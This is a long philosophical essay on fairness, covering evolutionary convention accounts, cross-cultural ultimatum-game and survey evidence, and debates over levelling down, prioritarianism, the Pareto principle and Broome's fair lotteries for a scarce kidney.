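Binmore thinks that fairness evolved to balance power, not to replace it. In hunter-gatherer societies that share meat equally, people still hoard food when they think they can get away with it. They mostly share because the others would otherwise mock, shun or eventually expel them. The economist Lionel Page (2026) develops this idea in *The Shocking Truth About Fairness*, arguing that fairness norms follow the distribution of bargaining power in the long run. If a norm gives powerful people much less than they could take by force, they will gradually weaken it.

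Page illustrates this with a story about Clovis, a king of the Franks. In 486 Clovis asked for a valuable vase on top of his share of the spoils of war, and a soldier objected that the king should get only what he won by lot. A year later Clovis split the soldier's skull with an axe.

But Page thinks unequal norms are more than propaganda by the powerful. Even slaves and tenants had some power, because they could work slowly or damage things. He argues that they often accepted an unequal arrangement as the best stable deal they could get, and complained when their superiors broke its terms. Feudal tenants wanted a lord who respected their customary rights. Enslaved people might call a master fair if he fed them properly and was not excessively violent. In 1819 the American educator Emma Willard defended women's education by arguing that it would make them better wives and mothers.

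These examples show that people can appeal to fairness within a very unequal system. They are weaker evidence that people thought the system itself was fair. A slave who publicly rejected slavery risked terrible punishment, so slaves' complaints to their masters may reflect what was safe to say more than what they believed. Willard, too, had to persuade people who accepted that women belonged at home.

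Page's examples also seem to conflict with Binmore's prediction that people will always think it fair for someone of high social status to get a smaller share than someone of lower status. In those examples, lords and masters had higher status and got much more. Binmore could reply that he is describing how people settle small everyday matters, but Page applies the theory to whole societies.

### Offering money to strangers

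If fairness is a convention, different societies should have different ideas about it. Researchers have tested this mostly with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

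People rarely play this way in rich Western societies. According to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, the most common offers are between 40 and 50 percent, and responders reject about half of all offers below 20 percent. The high offers don't show that proposers are fair-minded, because a selfish proposer who knows how responders behave will also prefer a high offer to a low one. If an offer of just under 20 percent has an even chance of rejection, the proposer will average a little over 40 percent of the money, whereas an offer of 40 percent, which responders nearly always accept, leaves the proposer with almost 60 percent.

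The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who cooperate little outside their families, offered about a quarter of the money on average. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who hunt in large crews and have detailed rules for dividing the catch, offered more than half. Henrich et al. (2004) found that differences in play were related to how people dealt with one another in everyday life. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) also found marked differences in three bargaining games across fifteen societies, from American undergraduates to hunter-gatherers in the Arctic, Africa and the Amazon.

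Responders also differ. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich found that most people in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji accepted offers of zero. The villagers were much less willing than American students to give up money to punish a low offer.

A study in India complicates the use of such results as evidence for inherited local conventions. In 2013 the anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace reported on the Pahari Korwa, a relatively isolated people who share a language and culture but live in separate villages. Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness* describes how they invited 340 people in 21 villages to play the ultimatum game. The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014) reports that the most common offer overall was 50 percent, but some villages offered around 30 percent and others as much as 70 percent. Responders accepted all but five of the offers.

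A norm shared by a whole cultural group can't explain differences this large between its villages. Lamba and Mace suggested that variation between societies, which other researchers attribute to inherited norms, may also come from individuals responding to their circumstances. Someone in a village where food is short might offer less without having a different idea of what is fair.

However, the villages may differ less than these figures suggest. The 21 villages had 340 players, or about 16 each, so if half were proposers, each village's average came from only about eight offers. One or two unusual offers could shift it considerably. Alternatively, each village could have its own convention, which would count against tribal or national norms but be consistent with Hume's and Binmore's accounts.

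### Children and other animals

In every culture studied, children as young as 4 will give something up to reject a division that leaves them with less than another child, according to *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024). This suggests that some of our concern with fairness is not just a local custom.

But a child who complains about getting less may only want more. Objecting to getting more than someone else is better evidence of a concern with fairness, and it develops less uniformly. According to *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children’s Cognition?*, this objection appears in middle childhood in some cultures but not in others. When an odd item is left over, American children tend to throw it away so that nobody gets more, whereas Ugandan children tend to hand it out. The Ugandan children may care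 just as much about equality but dislike waste more.

It is harder to establish whether other animals object to getting less. In a 2003 experiment, capuchin monkeys exchanged tokens for food. A monkey that received cucumber was less willing to take part when its neighbour received a grape, which capuchins much prefer. The monkey might have resented its neighbour's better treatment or simply wanted the grape it could see.

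Ritov and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by pooling the original data from 23 studies, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They compared three things:

- When a partner got a better deal, the odds that an animal would refuse were about 1.3 times as high, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).
- When the animals could see better food, whether or not a partner got it, the odds of refusal were about 1.7 times as high, and this result was significant (p = 0.03).
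- Among cases where better food was on view, it made no detectable difference whether a partner received it.

The last comparison counts most against the idea that the animals had a sense of fairness. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the estimate is imprecise and the analysis covered only tasks in which animals accept or refuse a reward. It left out all the studies of dogs, for example, many of which reported that they react to unequal treatment.

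A later experiment found contrary evidence for one species. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo and found that they refused more often when a partner got better food. In a further test, a machine sometimes handed out the food instead of a person, to check whether the bonobos were just disappointed in the experimenter. Disappointment couldn't explain the results, and fairness explained them only partly. Six animals from one zoo are not enough to overturn the larger analysis.

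If bats share blood but most animals don't compare their shares, cooperation can evolve without a sense of fairness. Binmore's account is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't explain why humans solved the problem of sharing by comparing what each person gets.

### Luck and merit in sixty countries

The ultimatum game mixes fairness with self-interest, since both players have money at stake. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this with a 2018 survey that asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries to divide money between two other people. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, the paper's final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026.

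Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* describes the experiment. Two workers did a small job online, and one received a $6 bonus while the other received nothing. A participant could keep this split, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. Some participants learned that chance had decided who got the bonus, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. A third group learned that chance had decided, but that half of any money they took from the winner would be lost, so an equal split would give each worker $2.

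The researchers measured the inequality that participants left in place on a scale from 0, for equal shares, to 1, where one worker got everything. The average was 0.366 when the inequality came from luck, 0.678 when it came from merit, and 0.417 when it came from luck but redistribution was costly. So the reason for the inequality mattered much more to participants than the cost of reducing it.

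About half the participants accepted inequality that came from merit but not from luck. Around 30 percent wanted equal shares in both cases, and just under 20 percent accepted inequality in both. These are estimates for whole populations, because each participant made only one decision. In Northern Europe and North America, over 60 percent held the merit-based view. In China and parts of East Asia, 35 to 40 percent accepted inequality even when it came from luck.

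This is the best evidence that views of fairness differ around the world, but some of the difference may be in beliefs about luck. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*) that in some cultures luck does not exist, because everything that happens has a meaning. Someone who thinks a lottery reflects fate or divine will might let the winner keep the money and still agree with a Norwegian that pure chance does not justify inequality.

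People may also accept an inequality they consider unfair. In a follow-up study, adults in Norway and Shanghai decided whether to equalise rewards between children, and those in Shanghai accepted more inequality. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* reports that people were more willing to accept inequality if they thought children should learn that life is not always fair, a belief that was stronger in Shanghai. A parent who accepts an unequal split for that reason must consider it unfair, because a fair split wouldn't teach the lesson.

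### What follows from an origin

Binmore says that if we had ended up with another way of sharing, it would seem as well founded to us as our own does. Even if he is right about how our sense of fairness evolved, Yancy can reply that where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. For example, we are right that 7 is a prime number, even though our ability to count presumably evolved because it was useful.

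The comparison helps Yancy less than it seems to. A forager who counts two wolves when there are three is in danger because of the third wolf, but one with unusual views about sharing gets into trouble because his neighbours disagree with him, whether or not they are right. If our views about fairness evolved to match our neighbours' views, we would probably find them convincing even if they were false. Yancy can still be a realist, but his strong feeling that equal thirds are fair is weaker evidence than he thinks.

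Xannon instead has to explain how a settled convention can be unfair. In the society of green and brown coats, greens get 2/3 of each pie they share with a brown. Sugden explained why people see breaking a convention as unfair. If that were the only kind of unfairness, a brown who demanded half would be acting unfairly, but a green who took 2/3 would not.

Hume judged conventions partly by their usefulness, but that doesn't rule out this one, which wastes nothing and leaves browns better off with 1/3 than with no deal. Rawls's veil of ignorance doesn't settle the matter either. If greens and browns are equally common, a party behind the veil who goes by the average expects half of each shared pie under this convention, the same as under equal division.

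Xannon could compare the convention with others in the same society. Perhaps greens share equally with greens, and everyone agrees that the colour of a coat is no reason to pay someone less. Browns could then argue that the division of pie conflicts with principles the greens already accept. Reformers often argue this way, and it can work. But it requires a suitable principle, and a society that ranked people by their coats in everything might not have one.

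Binmore goes further and says that nobody needs moral authority to want a different society. People who want one can find out which other equilibria are feasible and work together to reach one. He thinks it would have been pointless to urge the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. Yancy could agree that nobody would have listened and still say that the slaves were treated unfairly. Xannon can say so too, if he means that slavery violates the conventions he lives by. But if an Athenian slave owner replied that Athens had different conventions, Xannon would have to admit this and that he had no further standard by which the Athenians were mistaken.

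## Whether unfairness is bad in itself

The Athenian slave is a poor test of whether unfairness is bad in itself, because so much else is wrong with his life. His owner can beat him, work him to exhaustion and sell his children, and we can condemn all of that without comparing him to anyone else. A better test would be a case where someone fares worse than others for no good reason and nothing else is wrong.

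Cases of unfairness with no other bad effects are hard to find. Suppose a manager pays Gita 20 coins a day and Hugo 30 for the same work. Gita may resent this and stop trying. Hugo may come to think he is better than her, and the other workers may stop trusting the manager. If the gap lasts long enough, Hugo may buy the house Gita lives in and decide how much rent she pays. Someone who thinks unfairness is not bad in itself can object to all these effects and tell the manager to pay Gita and Hugo equally.

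The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon regards equality as an important political goal, but in *The diversity of objections to inequality* (2009) he reports that his reasons are diverse and that he could trace most of them to values other than equality. Harvard Kennedy School's *Why Does Inequality Matter*, a summary of his later book, lists several of these reasons. Inequality can make some people look inferior, give the rich control over other people's lives, deprive people of economic opportunities and corrupt elections. Incomes can also be unequal because of institutions that nobody can justify to the people who lose out under them.

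Some of these reasons are about fairness. If rich people buy influence over an election, the inequality is bad because it makes the election unfair, and we can still ask whether an unfair election is bad apart from the laws it leads to. So Scanlon hasn't reduced fairness to its effects. He thinks the variety of reasons helps the case for equality, since opponents are most convincing when they can portray equality as what *The diversity of objections to inequality* calls "a peculiarly abstract goal".

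Kaplow and Shavell also try to explain why fairness seems important in itself even though, in their view, it isn't. Rules of fairness often produce good results. Making wrongdoers compensate their victims, for example, discourages wrongdoing. Teaching children to be fair is also useful, because they grow up less inclined to take advantage of others. If this is right, people may feel that unfairness is bad even when it does no harm, because they were taught to be fair.

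To remove the effects of inequality, the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a world divided into two halves, neither of which knows that the other exists. People in one half have a level of well-being of 100, and people in the other are at 36 through no fault of their own. Nobody resents or has power over anyone in the other half. It is obviously bad that half the people are at 36. The question is whether it is also bad that they are worse off than the others.

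### Temkin's answer

The American philosopher Larry Temkin thinks unfairness is bad in itself. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he agrees with luck egalitarians that undeserved disadvantages are unfair, and argues that this unfairness makes an outcome worse to some extent. In *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014), he writes that it is unfair for one person to be worse off than another who is no more deserving. He therefore doesn't object if someone earns more than others by choosing to work longer hours.

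He would call the difference between the two halves of the divided world unfair, although nobody caused it. One could reject that claim and still think the manager's treatment of Gita is bad in itself.

Opponents often suspect that egalitarians are merely envious. Temkin replies that some people feel guilt or shame about being better off than others, which envy can't explain. Compassion doesn't fully explain it either, because it would make them regret that other people fare badly, but not that they themselves fare better.

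He also treats equality as one ideal among several, which the others can outweigh, and he doesn't claim that it matters a great deal.

### Blinding the sighted

Suppose half the people in a world are blind and half can see. We could make them equal by putting out the eyes of the sighted. The blind would gain nothing from this. Parfit named the resulting argument the levelling down objection in 1991, although opponents of equality had long used it, as Temkin notes in *Egalitarianism Defended*. It runs as follows:

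1. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it is always good in at least one respect.
2. Blinding the sighted would remove an inequality.
3. So blinding the sighted would be good in at least one respect.
4. But it would not be good in any respect, because it would benefit nobody.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Temkin rejects step 4. He thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, but he doesn't think we should blind anyone. These views are consistent because a change can make things better in one respect and worse overall.

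He adds that other ideals also have terrible implications if we pursue nothing else. Someone who cared only about total welfare would torture an innocent person if this gave enough other people a tiny benefit. We conclude that welfare isn't the only thing that matters, not that it doesn't matter at all. This is a good reply to people who accuse egalitarians of wanting to blind the sighted, but many opponents object instead that blinding the sighted wouldn't make things better in any way.

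Part of their reaction may be horror at the act. To set that aside, suppose a flash in the sky blinds the sighted and nobody could have prevented it. Many people would still deny that the world had improved in any way, so the objection doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong.

### Whether something can be bad but bad for nobody

Temkin thinks step 4 rests on a hidden premise, which he calls the Slogan. It says that one situation cannot be worse (or better) than another in any respect unless it is worse (or better) for someone in some respect. The words "in any respect" are essential, because an egalitarian could accept a premise that was only about which situation is worse overall and say that the loss of sight outweighs the gain in equality.

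Temkin offers counterexamples to the Slogan, obvious as it sounds. One adapts a problem of Parfit's about future generations. In it, people now live at a well-being level of 60. If they use up their resources and have children at once, they will live at 70 and their children at 40. If they save resources and wait a few years to have children, they and their children will all live at 55. The children will be different people in the two cases, because their parents will conceive them at different times.

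Most of us think that using up the resources is worse, but it is hard to say whom it is worse for. The parents gain from it. The children who live at 40 would not otherwise exist, and their lives are worth living. The children who would have lived at 55 never exist, and we don't harm people by failing to conceive them.

This shows that the Slogan isn't always true. But its defenders can restrict it to choices between situations in which the same people exist. The restricted Slogan would still apply to the flash in the sky, which blinds people who would have existed anyway. Temkin therefore needs a counterexample that doesn't depend on changing who exists.

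Temkin compares two afterlives. In the first, saints have a well-being of 80 and sinners 30, which is what they deserve. In the second, the saints still have 80, but the sinners have 95. Nobody is worse off in the second, so the Slogan implies that it is not worse in any respect. Temkin expects most people to find something bad about mass murderers faring better than saints.

The British philosopher John Broome replied that the second afterlife is worse for the saints because they suffer an injustice. Temkin answers that the saints may not know that the sinners exist, or may be happy for them. He then supposes that the injustice does harm the saints, but that other improvements outweigh the harm. If the saints end up at 85 after the harm is subtracted, and the sinners at 95, everyone is better off than in the first afterlife, but Temkin still thinks the second is worse.

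Temkin also considers an afterlife with no saints, in which the sinners live as well as saints deserve to. If that is unjust, the Slogan implies that the injustice is bad for the sinners, which is hard to believe. Broome denies that it is unjust. He thinks desert determines only that sinners should fare worse than saints, not how well either should fare. Temkin objects that there would then be no injustice if everyone's life were wretched, as long as decent people's lives were proportionately less wretched than those of thugs.

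People who don't believe in desert can ignore all this. Accepting Temkin's case doesn't require believing that anyone deserves to suffer, only that evil people shouldn't end up better off than good ones.

Broome's reply also gives egalitarians a defense. If an injustice can be bad for people who never notice it, egalitarians may say the same about inequality. They could say that the blind were worse off for living in an unfair world, and that the flash removed this harm. The Slogan would still be true, but nobody could use it to refute egalitarians. Egalitarians have a similar defense if we think it is good for people to get what they most deeply want, because some people deeply want equality.

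Marc Ramsay, in *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*, defends the premise by arguing that we can understand freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights as good for the people who have them, but that we can't understand equality of outcome this way. This is plausible, because a prisoner is worse off without his freedom even if he has forgotten what it was like, whereas it is hard to believe that blind people gain anything when strangers lose their sight. The sinners are a harder case for Ramsay, because getting what they deserve does not seem good for them.

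One can also keep the objection without the Slogan. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) accepts that some ideals matter even when they benefit nobody, but separates ideals that tie value to individuals in a particular way from those that don't. The afterlife with only sinners suggests how this might work. Each sinner has more than he deserves, and that fact about him is bad whether or not it is bad for him. But when the sighted go blind, no such fact changes about any individual who was already blind.

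Temkin says he doesn't understand people who give up the Slogan and still find the objection crushing. This seems too quick, since they may think that desert matters in itself and equality doesn't. His counterexamples remove the most popular reason for denying that inequality is bad in itself, but they don't show that it is bad. For that, he relies mainly on asking whether it isn't unfair for some people to be blind while others can see, and whether unfairness isn't bad.

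### Equality that counts only sometimes

An egalitarian could instead agree that there is nothing good about blinding the sighted, but hold that equality is valuable in itself in other circumstances. The philosopher Andrew Williams suggested calling this view conditional egalitarianism. It assumes that a feature can matter in one setting and not in another.

The simplest version counts equality only when the more equal outcome is better for at least one person. This can go wrong if, for example, we judge outcomes by total welfare minus twice the gap between two people, but ignore the gap whenever the more equal outcome benefits nobody.

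| Outcome | Ivan | Jana | Total | Gap | Total − 2 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 45 | 60 | 105 | 15 | 75 |

Moving from A to B makes Ivan worse off and helps no one, so equality doesn't count in that comparison and A is better, by 150 to 100. B is more equal than C and Ivan does better in it, so equality counts and B is better, by 100 to 75. C is more equal than A and Jana does better in it, so equality counts again and C is better, by 75 to 50. A is therefore better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, so none of the three is best.

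The circle disappears if we weight the gap at less than 1 instead of 2. But an ordinary egalitarian who used such a low weight would also rank A above B, because a loss to either person always lowers the score. The two would then agree about which outcomes are better overall and disagree only about whether levelling down is good in one respect.

The conditional egalitarian also has to explain why equality loses its value when everyone is blind. Temkin mentions the suggestion that universal blindness cancels the value of equality instead of outweighing it. This suggestion describes the view but gives little reason to believe it.

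### Priority for the worse off

Parfit proposed an alternative, now usually called prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express this is to count the square root of each person's welfare. In the divided world, people at 36 count for 6 and people at 100 count for 10, which is an average of 8. If everybody were at 65, each would count for about 8.06, so the equal world is slightly better by this measure, although its average welfare is 65 rather than 68.

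The calculation never compares one person with another, so it isn't a preference for equality, although it looks like one. If a flash in the sky blinded everyone who could see, reducing them from 100 to 36, each of them would count for 6 instead of 10, and nothing would have improved. A prioritarian therefore has no reason to take away anyone's sight, despite having a strong reason to cure people who are blind.

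Temkin thinks many people who call themselves egalitarians really hold this view. One way to test which view someone holds is to imagine raising the people at 100 to 10,000 and leaving the others at 36. The average score rises from 8 to 53, so a prioritarian sees only an improvement. An egalitarian may agree that the change is good overall but will think it has made the world more unfair.

The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that prioritarians also depart from the thinking behind the Slogan. Giving 13 units of welfare to someone at 36 raises that person's score by 1, while giving 13 units to someone at 100 raises that person's score by only about 0.63. Both people gain equally, but the first outcome improves more, so an outcome's goodness depends on something besides how much good people receive. Temkin concludes that it would be a mistake to prefer prioritarianism for staying closer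 to what is good for people.

He is only partly right. In the blinding case, people object that the change benefits nobody, and prioritarians never count such a change as an improvement.

Prioritarianism can't replace a concern with fairness. Gita complains that Hugo gets 30 coins for the same work, and she could complain of this even if they were both rich. The robber who got 12 years when another got 10 has the same kind of complaint. A prioritarian can say that prison makes him badly off, but the other robber's sentence doesn't affect how badly off he is. People who draw lots for something that only one of them can have also seem to care about more than who is worst off.

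### A proof that fairness can make everyone worse off

Temkin says only that unfairness makes an outcome worse in one respect. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, tried to show that this modest position leads to a less modest one. They call a way of ranking outcomes non-welfarist if it gives weight to anything besides people's welfare. The proof is short:

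1. Let *W* be a ranking that gives every complete description of a society a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If fairness counts for something in its own right, there must be two outcomes, Fair and Unfair, in which each person is exactly as well off as in the other, but *W*(Fair) > *W*(Unfair).
2. Change Unfair by giving each person a small extra amount, *e*, of something everybody wants. Call the result Unfair-II. Everyone is better off in Unfair-II than in Unfair, and so better off than in Fair.
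3. Assume that *W* is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the amount of this good makes only a small change in *W*. Then if *e* is small enough, *W*(Unfair-II) is still less than *W*(Fair).
4. So *W* ranks Fair above Unfair-II, although everyone is better off in Unfair-II. This violates the Pareto principle.

Their example is the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims. Wrongdoers do so in Fair. In Unfair, they pay fines instead and public insurance compensates the victims, so everyone is as well off as in Fair. Unfair-II is the same as Unfair except that it saves a penny per person in administrative costs.

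Suppose two people each have a welfare of 50, and *W* is total welfare plus 10 if wrongdoers compensate victims. Fair scores 110 and Unfair scores 100. If we raise both people in Unfair to 51, it scores 102, so *W* still ranks Fair higher. If we raise them to 56, Unfair scores 112 and ranks higher.

If the assumptions hold, anyone who gives unfairness any weight of its own, however small, must accept that it sometimes justifies an outcome that is worse for everyone. But a small weight can justify only a small sacrifice. In the example, under *W*, people never have to give up more than 5 units each. Someone who believes that wrongdoers should answer to their victims may not mind paying a penny to make that happen, and Temkin had already accepted a worse afterlife for everyone to avoid rewarding the sinners.

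Kaplow and Shavell find the result damaging because concern for people who might be treated unfairly seems to motivate many notions of fairness, and here those people lose along with everybody else. This is a serious problem for anyone who values fairness only for the sake of its beneficiaries. But Kaplow and Shavell count a taste for fairness as part of welfare, so victims who want compensation from the wrongdoer rather than an insurance office are worse off in Unfair, and an extra penny may not make up for it. The proof applies when the extra benefit outweighs all such feelings, and in those cases it is less clear that fairness should win.

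They also have a simpler argument that doesn't need continuity. Suppose every driver is equally likely to injure someone or to be injured, and all face the same costs. If one accident rule produces less total welfare than another, it produces less for each driver. So whenever fairness and total welfare favour different rules, following fairness makes every driver worse off. Real drivers differ, but Kaplow and Shavell think a consistent principle should also work for identical drivers.

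### Which rankings escape

Step 1 of the proof does not hold for a ranking that depends only on welfare. Each person is as well off in Fair as in Unfair, so such a ranking must give both outcomes the same number. Examples include total welfare, the prioritarian's square roots, and total welfare minus a penalty for the gap between Ivan and Jana. Kaplow and Shavell expressly allow such rankings to be egalitarian.

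A ranking that the proof doesn't apply to can still violate the Pareto principle. If the penalty is twice the gap, an outcome with Ivan at 100 and Jana at 60 scores 160 − 80 = 80, while one with both at 50 scores 100. The second outcome therefore ranks higher, although both people are better off in the first. A penalty of half the gap would avoid this.

The argument also applies to Temkin's own view, because he cares about how inequalities arise. Suppose Ivan has a welfare of 100 and Jana a welfare of 50 in each of two outcomes. In one, Jana gambled away her money, and in the other she was born with an illness. Temkin regards only the second inequality as unfair, even though welfare is the same in both outcomes, and this is all that step 1 requires.

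In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) tried to reconcile fairness with the Pareto principle by giving up other assumptions. He points out that one could drop continuity, rank outcomes by welfare, and use fairness only to break exact ties. The extra penny would then always be decisive. Kaplow and Shavell reply that nobody who took fairness seriously would let a billionth of a cent outweigh unfairness, however great. This seems right as a reply to the tie-breaking proposal.

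Chang's main proposal is more attractive. Under it, everyone has a right to the fairest outcome available, but people may waive this right if they all prefer something else. Fairness can therefore outweigh a large gain to others when even one person would lose, but not when everyone would gain, even slightly.

This proposal makes the comparison between two outcomes depend on whether a third is available. A tenant with a right to stay in her flat may agree to leave in return for a payment, but if the landlord could evict her anyway, she has no right to waive. Kaplow and Shavell think it absurd for a moral ranking to depend on this. They imagine Bill, the richest man in a starving society, using a trivial right to block a reform that would cost him a cent. Chang answers that no reasonable theory would call that society fair. This deals with the example but not the general objection, because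 anyone who accepts his proposal must still accept that which outcome is better can depend on what people could otherwise have insisted on. On this view, unfairness still matters for its own sake when somebody would lose by it, but it has no weight against a change that everybody wants.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) made a different objection in a comment on the original proof. They accepted that the result holds for a single society with fixed preferences. But many theorists use "welfarism" for the stronger view that every possible society must also rank outcomes by the same formula, whatever its people prefer. Proving this stronger view requires further assumptions about consistency.

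For example, one society might count Jana's welfare twice because Ivan's family once cheated hers out of its land, while another with a different history counts their welfare equally. Within each society, the ranking of outcomes depends only on welfare, and an outcome that is worse for both people never ranks higher. But which ranking a society uses still depends on a fact about fairness, in this case whether Ivan's family cheated Jana's.

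Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed in their reply, but said the point was irrelevant to their purpose, which was to attack principles such as the one that punishment should fit the crime. Choosing how much each person's welfare counts can't satisfy that principle, because it distinguishes between two outcomes in the same society even when each person is as well off in one as in the other. They seem to be right about that principle, but the extra weight on Jana's welfare shows that a concern with past wrongs can affect who gets what without ever making everyone worse off.

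## Fair lotteries and competing claims

A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Karin and Leo, who will both die soon without it. Karin would live another 10 years with the kidney, and Leo another 5. Someone who cares only about total benefit will give it to Karin. If the hospital draws lots instead, Leo may win, and the kidney will then add 5 years of life rather than 10. So if fairness ever makes it right to draw lots in such a case, fairness must matter independently of total benefit.

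*The Fairness of Lotteries* (Veldhuijzen, 2022) lists four other reasons for drawing lots: a draw is cheap and quick, it spares doctors from judging whose life matters more, losers may find it easier to accept than a rejection, and it leaves less room for favouritism. People also toss coins just to reach a decision, as when friends can't choose between two restaurants and aren't trying to be fair to either one.

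John Broome thinks that fairness itself sometimes requires a lottery. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argued that a utilitarian approach can't deal adequately with such cases. In 1990 he published a theory of fairness that he thought explained the value of lotteries better than any other he knew.

### Broome's theory of claims

We can add up the benefits to people and choose the option with the greatest total. But some rights settle the matter by themselves. For example, a hospital may not take a sleeping patient's liver just because someone else would get more use from it. Broome puts claims between benefits and such rights. We owe it to people to respect their claims, but other considerations can outweigh them.

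He illustrates this with a group that must send one member on a dangerous mission. All of them are equally likely to die, but one has a talent that makes her more likely to succeed. Her talent is a good reason to send her, but she has the same claim to stay behind as the others, since their lack of talent doesn't strengthen theirs. Sending her because of her talent may be right, but it overrides her claim and treats her unfairly.

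Claims can come from need, work, property or gratitude, among other sources. Broome has no general theory of which reasons are claims. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. She may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but not on everyone who has an onion.

If we only weighed claims against each other, the weaker ones would simply lose, which Broome thinks would fail to recognise that people are separate. He therefore says that fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. When people can divide the good, this means that

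A's share = strength of A's claim ÷ total strength of everyone's claims

If A's claim to 12 sacks of grain is twice as strong as B's, A should get 8 sacks and B should get 4. This is Aristotle's formula with claims in place of merit.

Under this formula, fairness is purely comparative for Broome. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney and the hospital throws it away, it has treated them perfectly fairly. This is a form of levelling down, and Broome doesn't recommend it. He holds that we should satisfy claims and that we should satisfy them proportionally. Fairness requires only the second, and saving a life is usually worth some unfairness.

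### Why a chance might help

Once the hospital decides to use the kidney, one patient will get all of it and the other none. Broome says a lottery can still give each of them "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", because each gets a chance. Holding a lottery is less fair than giving them both nothing, but fairer than giving the kidney to one of them without one.

In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning doubts that a chance at a good can substitute for the good itself. Suppose several hungry people want one can of food, and the distributor first gives each of them a can opener. Everyone has reason to take one, since the winner will need it, but it would be a mean joke to tell the losers that at least they got a can opener. In another of Henning's cases, a rescuer can save only one of two people, and may either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. If you think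 the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's, you have no reason to pay for the coin toss. Your prospects are the same either way, so the chance doesn't seem to be a further benefit.

According to Piller, this argument rests on a misreading of Broome. On Piller's reading, a lottery partly satisfies the demand for equal treatment, not each person's claim to the kidney, because giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, whether or not a chance is worth having. Broome's wording is ambiguous, but Piller's version is easier to defend because it doesn't require that losers receive anything of value.

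It still needs to explain why equal chances matter more than other forms of equal treatment, such as considering both patients equally carefully and then picking one. Spiekermann (2021) suggests part of an answer in *Good reasons for losers*. Losers deserve a reason to accept the result, and Spiekermann thinks equal chances beforehand do not provide one unless the result could also easily have gone the other way. A surgeon who tosses a coin can truthfully tell Leo that he could easily have been chosen, but one who secretly favoured Karin from the start cannot, even if Leo thought he had an even chance.

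Suppose Leo wins the draw, but an equally needy third patient arrives before the operation and the hospital decides to draw again. Broome thinks lottery winners have a justified complaint if a later lottery for the same benefit ignores their win, but the philosopher Gerard Vong disagrees. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* agrees with Broome and argues that people can have a good reason to complain and still not complain, because other reasons outweigh it. For instance, Leo might keep quiet out of sympathy for the new patient, even though he has a right to object.

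### Ten years or five

Suppose that the strength of a patient's claim follows the number of years the patient would gain. Karin's claim is then twice as strong as Leo's, and a lottery that follows Broome's formula gives her two chances in three. The hospital's options are:

| Choice | Karin's chance | Leo's chance | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Karin the kidney | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Weighted lottery | 2/3 | 1/3 | 8.3 |
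| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| Throw the kidney away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted lottery yields (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 5) = 8.3 years on average, although the winner will live for either 10 years or 5.

Giving the kidney to Karin loses no expected years but gives Leo's claim no weight. The weighted lottery loses about 1.7 expected years and gives both claims their due weight in the procedure. The coin toss loses 2.5 expected years and is less fair to Karin, because it treats her claim as no stronger than Leo's. A hospital that accepts these claim strengths therefore has no fairness-based reason to prefer the coin toss to the weighted lottery.

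Fairness sacrifices fewer years of life when the patients would benefit by similar amounts. If Leo would gain 9 years, Karin's chance in a weighted lottery would be 10/19, and the average gain would be about 9.5 years. The hospital would give up only about half a year on average to avoid ignoring a claim nearly as strong as hers.

However, Broome's theory does not assume that claims depend on years gained. As Piller points out, we first have to decide what people have a claim to. If sick people simply have a claim to treatment, Karin's and Leo's claims are equal and the coin toss is the fair lottery. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, their ages matter. Leo might have the stronger claim if he is 25 and Karin is 70, even though he would gain fewer years.

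*How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) separates the strength of a claim from its amount. If Romeo owes Abram 20 coins and Benvolio 60, he has an equally strong reason to repay each of them, but Benvolio's claim is to a larger amount. Perhaps Karin's claim is likewise larger than Leo's without being stronger. A coin toss would then treat them equally, since it gives each of them half of what they could gain, 5 expected years for Karin and 2.5 for Leo.

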